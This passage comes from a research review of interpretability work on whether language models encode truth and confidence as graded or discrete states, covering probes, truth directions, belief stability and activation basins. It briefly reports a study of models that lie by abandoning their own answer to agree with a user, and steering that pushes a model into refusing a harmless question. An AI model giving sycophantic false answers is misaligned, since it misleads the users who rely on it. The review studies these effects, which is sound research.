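For each of 50 questions, Armstrong and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, then averaged these differences to get a direction. For each new question, they chose the answer whose activation lay furthest along that direction. They report that, in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this was more accurate than choosing the answer with the highest token probability, by 10 to 32 percentage points on science questions and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract false answers.

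However, their baseline scored each answer separately, by the average log-probability of its words. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) calls this cloze scoring and contrasts it with lettered scoring, in which the model sees all the options and picks a letter. With cloze scoring, a correct answer in unusual words can score lower than a wrong one in common words, even if the model would choose the correct one from a list. The direction also used 50 labelled examples, while the baseline used none. And the gain disappeared when a model wrote its own answers to trivia questions. Using the direction to choose among five answers gave an accuracy of 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the different format of the answers.

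Hidden states add much less when the baseline is stronger. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much they add to a combination of output signals for one Qwen and one Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, they raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a fixed knowledge base, the gains were only 0.0016 and 0.0040. All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero. But the second task left little room for improvement, because the identity of the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen.

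*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) also found that controlling for output confidence removed 60% of the raw probe signal on average across 14 models. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did, a difference within the noise. That paper points out that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which a model need not represent. A probe might give an answer a 30% chance of being right only because the model usually gets questions about obscure people wrong, much as an insurer estimates a driver's risk from their age.

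One way to control for difficulty is to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that, early in a model's reasoning, hidden states added little to the prediction of errors across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. So hidden states seem to contain some information that isn't in the output, though much less than comparisons with a weak baseline suggest. This information needn't be graded, since a single extra yes-or-no state could also improve the prediction of errors.

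### Controls that narrow the gap

An accurate probe is not enough to show that a model represents truth. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a flexible enough probe can recover anything computable from the input, so accuracy means little without a stated control. A linear probe's failure is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present at another layer or in a nonlinear form.

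A common control, from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the formula for the resulting measure, called selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

A probe with 92% accuracy on real labels and 85% on random ones has a selectivity of only 7 points, and may mostly be memorising its examples. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), by contrast, probes for whether a count was odd or even were almost perfect, while their controls stayed within 0.2 points of 50%. Accuracy on random labels depends on the activations as well as the probe's own capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that it dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights, so an untrained model is a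 useful second baseline.

Testing a probe on new topics and wordings helps rule out features that merely accompany truth. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a direction meant to capture what a model knows scored 0.865 on one dataset, but only 0.349 without the part associated with wording. Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction from science questions also worked on world history. On TruthfulQA, however, the science direction gained only 5 to 13 points in three models, while directions fitted to TruthfulQA itself gained 38 to 45. If each subject needs its own direction, the readings are hard to treat as one scale of confidence.

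But a probe on the two-state model from the start of this section could pass all of these tests. It would do badly on random labels and could work equally well for every topic. The tests help establish that a probe reads truth, but they don't show whether the model represents truth in degrees.

Regression on graded targets addresses that question more directly. Researchers can train a probe to predict the strength of the evidence in the prompt, from a rumour to a school register, instead of true/false labels. Random controls work here too. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled its targets ten times and compared the probe's error with the average error on the shuffled versions. An error of 0.10 with the real targets and 0.25 with the shuffled ones would be a 60% reduction.

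A probe's readings can fit the strength of the evidence well even if the model only accepts or rejects claims. Suppose the strength of the evidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the model accepts every claim above 0.5 and rejects the rest. The average strength would be 0.75 for accepted claims and 0.25 for rejected ones, so knowing only which group a claim was in would explain 75% of the variation in strength. With three equally wide categories, it would explain 89%. A more useful test is whether the readings still rise with the evidence among accepted claims, and among rejected ones. If the model only accepts or rejects claims, they wouldn't, except by chance, as long as the scatter in the readings was unrelated to the evidence.

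Even if the readings rise within each category, the probe may be detecting the evidence rather than a credence. The activations must carry some information about the prompt, so the output of a probe trained on prompts with one, two or three witnesses could reflect only the number of witnesses. Researchers can make this explanation less likely by showing that the probe also works on evidence of similar strength in a different form, such as one reliable document instead of three unreliable witnesses. A good fit also does not reliably predict whether steering along the probe's direction will change what the model does. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), steering failed for a trait whose probe explained about 80% of the variation and succeeded for one whose probe explained about 74%.

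## What have truth probes found: two states, three, or a continuum?

Researchers usually label a truth probe's training statements "true" or "false", so the probe has two classes however the model represents truth. A newer probe adds a third class for claims the model has no information about, and a September 2026 study uses it to measure how stable a model's beliefs are.

### From one direction to several

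A truth direction is a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. CCS, which needs no labels, was an early method of looking for one. According to *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), inference-time intervention, a method from 2023, made models more truthful by shifting their activations along such directions. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then found that a trained probe was hardly necessary, because subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones gave a direction that worked at least as well. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained that many probes failed on negated statements because truth occupied two dimensions instead of one.

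*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports that a direction fitted to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it usually ranked false negated statements above true ones. This can happen if the activations have one coordinate that is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and a second that is the same for affirmative statements but has the opposite sign for negated ones. The two coordinates are identical on affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those may rely mostly on the second, in which case it will get negations wrong. A direction fitted to both kinds of statement had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated ones.

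Each coordinate in this example has only two values, so adding a dimension doesn't make truth more graded, and a continuum needs only one dimension. The number of dimensions therefore doesn't determine whether a model represents truth in degrees.

### How a truth direction can arise in training

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that separating true claims from false ones helps a model predict text, because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. In 2,913 news articles, annotators had marked as false about 2% of the events they were certain about. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. So a model that recognises one falsehood can better predict what comes next. After a sentence calling the moon landing a hoax, for example, it can raise the probability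 that "flat" follows "The Earth is".

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial language. Each training example named a subject and its attribute, then another subject and its attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ, both attributes were correct. Otherwise, the software drew both at random. A model that works out which kind of example it is reading can save up to

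H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the last attribute. This is 1 bit if ρ = 0.5, but only 0.08 bits if ρ = 0.99.

That small benefit was enough for a one-layer transformer trained with ρ = 0.99 to learn to distinguish true examples from false ones. It memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could separate the two kinds of example only after about 7,500, and the change was abrupt. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised answer for the second subject whenever the first attribute was wrong.

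The layer in effect compares the attribute in the text with the one it has memorised. If they match, parts of the two signals cancel, leaving a shorter vector. The network then rescales every vector to a standard length, which enlarges whatever remains, including the prediction for the second subject. A correct first attribute therefore makes the model more confident about the second.

In this experiment truth is a single yes-or-no variable, which the model uses to adjust a graded prediction. But this doesn't show that models represent truth as all-or-nothing, because the evidence was almost always conclusive. With 512 possible attributes, a correct first attribute makes the odds that the whole example is true 0.99/(0.01/512), or about 50,000 to 1, and an incorrect one rules it out. A network that tracked the exact probability would therefore look almost the same as one with two states. A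 better test would use an artificial language in which some first attributes are only weak evidence.

Ravfogel and colleagues describe this as one possible mechanism, and real models are much more complicated. But they found a similar effect in Llama 3 8B. Putting two false sentences before a factual one, rather than true sentences, divided the probability of the correct word by about 4.5. Steering from the average false activation towards the average true one tended to raise that probability again.

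### Clusters in real models

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how right and wrong answers are arranged in the activations of 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, probes worked best on activations reduced to between two and eight dimensions. When the researchers swapped parts of the activations between right and wrong answers in five models, at most five dimensions carried the causal effect.

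Within those few dimensions, a very simple rule did about as well as a trained probe. Let *d*₁ be an activation's distance from the average for right answers and *d*₀ its distance from the average for wrong answers. The rule gives the answer a score of

σ(d₀ − d₁),

which is 0.5 when the activation is equally far from both averages. Cho and colleagues call this score confidence, but like any probe's output, it may also reflect an answer's wording.

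Cho and colleagues also tried splitting the right answers and the wrong answers into two or three clusters each. This made detection slightly worse, so they conclude that each group forms a single cluster. If a model accepted some right answers and rejected others, and these states were far apart, the right answers should have formed two clusters. The result therefore counts somewhat against widely separated states. But overlapping states can look like one cluster, as in the earlier two-state example, where the probe had an AUROC of 0.92. The probes in this study had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97.

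Steering gives only weak evidence of a continuum. As Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2-7B further towards truth, its error rate fell steadily from 0.61 to 0.52. This is an average over 617 questions, so each answer could still have flipped suddenly, at a steering strength that varied between questions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) measured answer probabilities instead in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They found that steering changed the probability Llama-8B gave to the right answer, but didn't reliably change which answer it gave the highest probability. We would expect this if the state were graded, but the added vector might also have changed the output probabilities without acting through a belief state.

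A probe that measures a single scale of confidence should also work across subjects, but probes often don't. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone, its average AUROC on three other datasets ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several datasets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models. Ying and colleagues trained probes on one of five kinds of truth, such as logical or fictional truth. These probes generally worked on the other four kinds, but did little better than chance at detecting lies in which a model abandoned its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all five kinds and these lies worked on all of them.

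Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain both general and specialised truth directions. Steering with the specialised directions slightly widened the gap between right and wrong answers on average, whereas steering with the general direction narrowed it. The general direction may be a mixture that is useful to researchers but that the model doesn't use. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) find that truth directions appear in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and that even a simple instruction to judge correctness changes them. None of these results establishes a common scale of credence.

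### A probe with a third class

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that a two-class probe must label every claim true or false, even if the model has no information about it. They define three cases by how strongly the model's knowledge supports a claim and its negation. The claim is true for the model if support for it reaches a threshold, false if support for its negation does, and neither if both fall short.

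Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, half of them or so negated. For the third class they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They then built their probe as follows:

1. Run the model on each statement and save the activation at every token, because the information about truth might not be at the last one.
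2. Train a classifier to find the tokens that best distinguish true statements from all the others.
3. Relabel the highest-scoring tokens as positive if they come from the part of the statement that settles its truth, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". Relabel all other tokens as negative.
4. Train a second classifier on these relabelled tokens. This is the "is-true" probe.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 to get an "is-false" probe and an "is-neither" probe.
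6. Turn the three scores into probabilities with a softmax.
7. Use a separate set of statements to turn the scores into sets of labels that contain the right label with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. A set with two labels shows that the probe is uncertain.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their new probe classified statements more accurately than two-class probes and transferred better from one subject to another. The two-class probes often confidently classified claims about invented cities as true or false, even when they were allowed to abstain. Asking the models directly also worked poorly, because they tended to overuse one answer.

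Steering along the is-true direction raised the probability of correct endings relative to random ones, by nearly three times as much as steering along a simple difference of averages. The steering comparison didn't include the is-neither direction, so although researchers can read a third class from the activations, the results don't show that the models use it.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the is-true and is-false directions weren't opposites. The two directions scored 1.93 on a measure that is 1 for a single axis and 2 for two independent directions. The researchers take this to show that models encode truth and falsehood asymmetrically, but the score may mostly reflect the third class, invented statements. The is-true probe separates true statements from both false and invented ones. If the three groups formed the corners of an equilateral triangle, the is-true and is-false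 directions would be 120 degrees apart, even with truth and falsehood perfectly symmetrical.

### What does "neither" mean?

Interpreting the "neither" class as middling confidence doesn't fit the examples well. The three-class probe is meant to put both the claim that Staakess is in Marbate and its negation in that class. But there are about 200 countries, so someone who knew nothing about a city should give a low credence to its being in any particular one. A probe for credence should therefore treat the claim as probably false and its negation as probably true.

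If the third class were intermediate confidence on a straight line from false to true, a linear is-neither probe would also struggle, because no single cut-off separates undecided statements at 0.5 from both false ones at 0 and true ones at 1. The probe's success suggests that the invented statements lie off that line.

The success of a three-class probe doesn't rule out a continuum, because a model can represent graded confidence along a curve. Suppose a model with confidence *c* stores the pair (*c*, 4*c*(1 − *c*)). False claims are then at (0, 0), undecided ones at (0.5, 1) and true ones at (1, 0), so a probe can pick out the undecided claims by their second number. A claim with confidence 0.75 is at (0.75, 0.75), on the curve between the undecided and true claims. A three-class probe would work well on this model even though its confidence varies continuously.

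Ignorance is a better interpretation of "neither" for invented cities. Under Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's definition, a claim and its negation can both have very little support, whereas their probabilities must add up to 1. But the definition also puts a fair coin in the "neither" class, even if the model represents the coin as fair, because heads and tails each have a support of 0.5.

The probe might also be detecting something simpler than ignorance, such as strange names. Or the model might recognise that the places don't exist, in which case it has reached a verdict about them rather than suspended judgment. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that researchers still need to check whether invented names are good stand-ins for what a model doesn't know.

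One test would be to tell the model that Staakess is a city in Marbate. The names would be just as strange, but a model that had suspended judgment should now accept the claim. Another would be to run the probe on claims about coin tosses and about real people for whom the model has conflicting evidence. If the probe assigned "neither" only to claims with invented names, it would be a poor measure of suspended judgment.

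### Four criteria, applied to probes

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested linear probes against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for a belief-like state. They trained the probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens.

Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which is evidence of use. Training on varied data made the directions work consistently across subjects, as uniformity requires. Coherence was only moderate. Results were especially encouraging for individual attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism.

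This is probably the most direct evidence so far that models contain something belief-like. It is weaker evidence about whether that state is graded, since an all-or-nothing belief could meet all four criteria.

Moderate coherence doesn't distinguish all-or-nothing belief from graded credence either. In the earlier two-state example, the probe's output was σ(2*x*) for a reading of *x*. Suppose the model accepts a claim and rejects its negation, and the probe reads 0.5 for the claim and −1.5 for the negation. It would output about 0.73 and 0.05, which add up to 0.78. The model's two verdicts are consistent, but the probabilities look incoherent because the readings are noisy. A model with slightly incoherent credences could produce the same numbers.

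### Measuring how stable a belief is

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) adapt Leitgeb's theory of rational belief to measure how stable each of a model's beliefs is. In Leitgeb's theory, a belief is rational if your credence in it would stay high when you learned other things you don't disbelieve. They tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on the same three subjects as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, using the same kind of probe.

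The probe gives each statement a probability of being true, false or neither. Dies and colleagues count the statement as a belief if "true" is the most probable class, as a disbelief if "false" is, and as suspended belief if "neither" is. Let *X* be the set of statements that the model either believes or suspends belief in, and let *t* be the lowest probability of "true" among its beliefs. The stability of a belief *P* is then

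γ(P) = (number of other statements x in X for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of other statements in X).

If *t* is 0.5, and *P* has conditional probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 given four other statements, its stability is 3/4.

To estimate the conditional probabilities, Dies and colleagues gave the model sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*" and trained another three-class probe on the activations. In the training data, the conditional had the same label as *P* if *x* was labeled "true" or "neither", and the label "neither" if *x* was labeled "false". They used the probability this probe assigned to "true" as their estimate of Pr(*P* | *x*). They did this for roughly 700,000 to a million pairs of statements for each model and subject.

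Average stability was highest for cities, at 0.88 for the median model, compared with 0.74 for words and 0.71 for medicines. Dies and colleagues then tried to predict each belief's stability using only the probability the probe gave it. For beliefs not used in fitting, the probability explained somewhat less than half of the variation in stability, with a median R² of 0.46 for cities, 0.47 for words and 0.39 for medicines.

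They also tested whether stability predicts behaviour. They asked each model whether a statement was true or false, then challenged its answer three times with remarks such as "Are you sure about that?" Let *u*₀ be the probability the model gave its first answer at the start, and *u*ₖ the probability it gave that same answer after *k* challenges. Their measure of movement was

M = (|u₁ − u₀| + |u₂ − u₁| + |u₃ − u₂|) / 3.

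A model that went from 0.95 to 0.90, 0.80 and then 0.85 would have moved by about 0.067 per challenge on average. The measure counts movement in either direction, so a model that becomes more confident when challenged also scores higher.

Dies and colleagues compared pairs of beliefs to which the probe had given similar probabilities. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medicines and 0.022 for words. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and entirely below zero in one, and it included zero in the other 24.

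### Where the threshold comes from

The study doesn't show that models have a threshold for belief, because picking the most probable class would produce three categories even if the probabilities varied smoothly. A statement with probabilities of 0.36 for true, 0.33 for false and 0.31 for neither counts as a belief, though nothing in the model has to change abruptly when "true" becomes the most probable class.

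Dies and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold, which they call a "support floor", depends on the model, the subject and the probe. It ranged from 0.357 to 0.557. The most probable of three classes must have a probability of at least 1/3, and if one class is practically ruled out, the more probable of the other two must have at least about 1/2. In 12 of the 36 combinations, the threshold was between 0.500 and 0.510, as expected if this arithmetic determined it. Because the threshold is the lowest value in a sample, testing more statements can lower it but never raise it.

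Low stability is also hard to interpret, because most of the paired statements are unrelated. Learning that one city is in India shouldn't change anyone's credence that another is in France, so if a model had coherent credences, nearly all its beliefs about cities would have a stability close to 1. A lower score may mean that an irrelevant sentence disturbed the activations or the probe, not that the belief depended on other beliefs. For cities, the probe had put about half of the conditioning statements in the "neither" class, which was built from invented places.

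Another possible explanation for why stability predicts behaviour is that it may measure the model's confidence better than a single probe reading does. The probability the probe gives a statement presented alone is one noisy reading of that confidence, while stability summarises more than a thousand readings of the same statement in different contexts. Two beliefs could both have a reading of 0.9 when the model was more confident in one of them, and that one would tend to be more stable and to move less under challenge. To test this, researchers could average the probe's readings over many rewordings of each statement, match beliefs on that average and see whether stability still predicts behaviour.

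Different models tended to agree about which beliefs were stable. After Dies and colleagues removed the variation that probability predicted, 99% of the correlations between pairs of models were positive, with medians of 0.23 to 0.31 depending on the subject. The remaining variation is therefore unlikely to be only random noise. But every model read the same statements, and Dies and colleagues acknowledge that features of the statements could explain the agreement. For example, rare names or the word "not" might make a statement's readings less steady in every model. The 83.3% figure has the same limitation, because the 36 combinations reuse the same three sets of statements and aren't independent.

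## Do transformer activations vary smoothly or settle into discrete regions?

Truth probes leave the question open partly because nobody knows how confident a model should be in each claim. If researchers generate the training text themselves, they can calculate the right degree of confidence after every token and look for it in the activations. Small transformers trained on such text represent finely graded probabilities. But when researchers gradually alter the activations of larger models, the output often stays nearly the same and then changes suddenly, which looks more like discrete states.

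### Tracking a hidden state

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on the output of hidden Markov models, which are random processes whose current state an observer can't see. Their main example has three states, each with its own token (A for state 1, B for state 2 and C for state 3). At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the token of the state it is now in with probability 0.85, and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075. An A is therefore good but not conclusive evidence for state 1.

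An ideal observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state. If the first token is A, the probabilities become 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. Suppose the next token is B. The observer updates as follows:

1. Allow for movement between states. State 1 now has a probability of 0.85 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.075 × 0.05 = 0.7725, and states 2 and 3 have 0.11375 each.
2. Multiply each number by the probability that the state emits B. This gives 0.7725 × 0.075 = 0.0579, 0.11375 × 0.85 = 0.0967 and 0.11375 × 0.075 = 0.0085.
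3. Divide by the total, 0.1632, so that the probabilities add up to 1. They are now about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

Shai and colleagues call these three numbers a "belief state", which is a probability distribution, or set of credences, rather than an outright belief. An observer in the belief state (0.36, 0.59, 0.05) might suspend judgment about all three states.

Because the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief state is a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. The belief states that an observer can reach form an intricate fractal pattern inside the triangle. To look for this pattern, Shai and colleagues took the 64 numbers in the last layer's activation **a** and used linear regression to fit

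**b** ≈ W**a** + **c**,

where **b** is the ideal observer's belief state. The fitted points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004, which corresponds to typical errors of about 0.02. For comparison, rounding evenly spread probabilities into three equal categories would produce errors of about 0.1. It is hard to see how a model that stored only its best guess about the state could do this well.

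The controls make it unlikely that the pattern is an artifact of the regression. The fractal appeared gradually during training, and a regression fitted to 20% of the inputs did about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

A second process tested whether the activations encode only next-token probabilities. It emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ. An observer who doesn't know where the process is in this cycle can have different belief states that imply the same prediction for the next token. The transformer represented these states differently. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The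 match required activations from all the layers together, so a probe at one layer could miss graded confidence that the model has.

These experiments strongly support the information condition on credence, because the activations vary finely with the evidence. They are weaker evidence that the transformer uses this information, because Shai and colleagues didn't test whether it relies on these representations to carry out Bayesian updates.

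### From toy processes to language models

Real text depends on too many hidden facts for a model to store a probability for every combination. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five processes running in parallel, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. A joint representation would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. Eleven dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations. When the researchers added noise that made the separate representation less accurate, models still learned it first. This weakens the argument that credences take too much storage, at least for a system that can treat most questions separately.

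Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea had a model write text while steering it at every token along one of eight unrelated directions, switching between them from time to time according to a known random process. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer, with 110 million parameters, on the text alone. A linear regression on its activations explained 49% of the variation in the ideal observer's probabilities. The regression's best guess about the active direction was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer.

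However, the regression explained 41% of the variance for a control model trained on text with a different switching pattern, so most of the result doesn't depend on the model having learned how the hidden state moves. An R² of 0.49 is also low enough that a noisy record of the most likely direction might account for much of it.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of a graded state in a model trained on ordinary text. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions closely matched the distribution. As the average of the numbers varied from 300 to 700, the activations moved along a smooth curve. The researchers could work out a probe direction for an average of 350 from the directions for 300 and 400, as one would expect from a continuous scale but not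 from unrelated categories.

Much of this reflects the numbers rather than the model's confidence, since a model can be certain that a source is widely scattered. But in one test, the source's average jumped from 300 to 700 while its scatter stayed the same. The model's predictions quickly centred on the new average but became more spread out, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Since the source's scatter hadn't changed, the extra spread looks like temporary uncertainty about what the source was doing.

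Nobody has found anything as clear for the hidden variables of ordinary prose. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the activations of Gemma 2 9B for triangles and similar shapes, using a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many candidate features. Features can form a triangle even if each one covers a separate category and the model never represents a mixture, so Levinson checked whether an activation's position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five of 13 candidates passed on at least one set of samples. Only one of those also had a high steering score, at 0.419, though randomly assembled groups of features scored up to 0.358. That candidate seemed to concern grammatical person, so even if it is real, it doesn't represent confidence in a factual claim.

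### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

The case for discrete regions comes from experiments that change a model's activations. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Heimersheim and Mendel took GPT-2 small's activations on real text and rotated them in random directions. The model's output stayed on a plateau, barely changing until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Randomly generated activations had no such plateau around them.

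Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between two real activations instead. They took prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". Let **A** and **B** be the activations at that word after the first layer. They replaced **A** with

**A** + α(**B** − **A**)

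for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, ran the rest of the model each time, and measured how far the last layer's activation had moved. For this pair, the distance stayed almost flat, rose sharply and then flattened again. For similar prompts, such as ones ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it rose almost in a straight line.

Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Models with random weights had nearly straight curves. The models had between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Janiak and colleagues mention similar results in several other model families, though not in Gemma.

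The pairs of similar prompts are the most relevant to confidence. Distances are measured relative to the total change, so going from "mist" to "dust" may change the output only slightly, but the output changes in proportion to α. The activations for a claim supported by a rumour and the same claim supported by a letter might differ in much the same way. If so, a model could have sharp boundaries between unrelated sentences and still respond smoothly to evidence.

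In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) studied where the jumps come from in GPT-2 Large. The curves became sharper as more layers separated the altered activation from where they measured the effect. Holding attention outputs fixed made little difference, but the plateaus disappeared when they fixed the outputs of the feed-forward networks, the part of each layer that processes each token separately.

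Small distortions can build up across layers. Suppose each layer turns a value *x* between 0 and 1 into 3*x*² − 2*x*³, which moves values slightly away from 0.5. One layer turns 0.4 into 0.35, and five layers turn it into 0.03. Five layers turn 0.6 into 0.97. If confidence went through something like this, it would be graded in early layers and close to all-or-nothing in late ones, even though no single layer would contain a sharp cut-off.

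*Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) points out that whether a region is flat also depends on how one measures the output. If the probability of the most likely word drops, a measure based on probabilities changes, but one based on the printed word changes only if another word becomes the most likely.

### Error correction and basins

One explanation for plateaus is that models need to remove noise. Models are thought to represent more features than they have dimensions. If so, the features' directions can't all be at right angles, and each active feature slightly disturbs the others. A network could correct this by ignoring small disturbances while still responding to the features themselves.

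Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 was more sensitive to changes towards other real activations than to random changes. Heimersheim became less confident in this result after helping develop a better baseline in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024).

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, designed a more specific test. They rotated an early activation towards a candidate feature, such as gender or wealth, and recorded the angle at which the effect on a late layer passed a threshold. They then did the same for mixtures of two features. Let *u* and *v* be the amounts of change along the two directions, each divided by the amount needed to pass the threshold alone. They fitted the points where mixtures passed it with

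uᵖ + vᵖ = 1.

If *p* = 2, a mixture has the same effect as a single feature once each direction is rescaled. A higher *p* means the model is less sensitive to mixtures. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a change along one of them to have the same effect. This is about 6% larger if *p* is 2.4, and approaches 41% larger as *p* increases.

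The average *p* was 2.42 for directions found by comparing prompts that differed in one concept, 2.28 for features from a sparse autoencoder, and between 2.03 and 2.05 for random directions and other controls. The result for concept directions held in six models, so the effect seems real, though it is modest. It may be larger for the models' true features, because in a small artificial network with known features, *p* was between 3 and 3.4 and fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated away from those features.

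Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus may have another cause. Real activations may lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full activation space, and the layers may move altered activations back to that surface without correcting individual features.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped these regions in more detail. They moved an activation around a circle and measured how much several layers stretched or compressed each part of the circle. Pairs of real activations usually sat in separate compressed regions, or basins, with a stretched barrier between them. Pairs of artificial activations with similar statistics tended to share one basin. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model.

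Finlayson and colleagues also found basins for particular features. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals and compliant answers fell into different basins. Moving just the first token of an answer to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin made the model refuse. English, Chinese and Greek text had separate basins too. Steering English text towards the bottom of the Chinese basin left 10.6% of tokens unambiguously non-Chinese, slightly better than the 11.2% left by adding the best fixed amount every time.

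This is the best evidence so far that something like discrete states affects what models do. But refusal and language are already close to all-or-nothing, since most answers either refuse or don't, and most words belong to one language. Finlayson and colleagues expect very similar activations to behave in a more complicated way, because they may lie on a continuous surface. Activations for one claim at different levels of confidence could well be that similar.

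### Can a graded state have plateaus?

The two bodies of evidence are compatible. The posteriors in small transformers show that the architecture can represent graded probabilities and that ordinary training on prediction can produce them, but not that a large model does this for factual claims. In the toy processes, tracking the hidden state was the whole task, and a small error in the probabilities made later predictions worse. In ordinary text, whether a model's credence about where a botanist went to school is 0.6 or 0.7 will hardly ever affect the next word.

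Plateaus don't show that states are all-or-nothing, because graded states also need protection from noise. On a surface covered in pits, a ball given a small push in any direction stays in the same pit. In a long groove, the ball rolls back after a sideways push but stays wherever it is put along the groove. Error correction could keep a model's confidence in such a groove while still allowing every value between 0 and 1.

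Random pushes can hardly distinguish pits from grooves. Each OLMo-7B activation has 4,096 numbers, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 1/64, with any given direction. Both hypotheses therefore predict a plateau, because less than 2% of a random push would typically be along a confidence groove and the rest would be sideways.

Moving between two real activations has a different problem, because the halfway point may not be what the model would produce with intermediate evidence. Sarfati and colleagues found that, with their lists of numbers, going halfway in a straight line from activations for an average of 300 to activations for an average of 700 gave predictions that were much too spread out for a source with an average of 500. Steering along the curve of real activations worked better. Likewise, a sudden jump between a rejected claim and an accepted one might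 occur because the straight path left that curve and later layers returned the activation to one end of it.

### Measuring plateaus along a confidence direction

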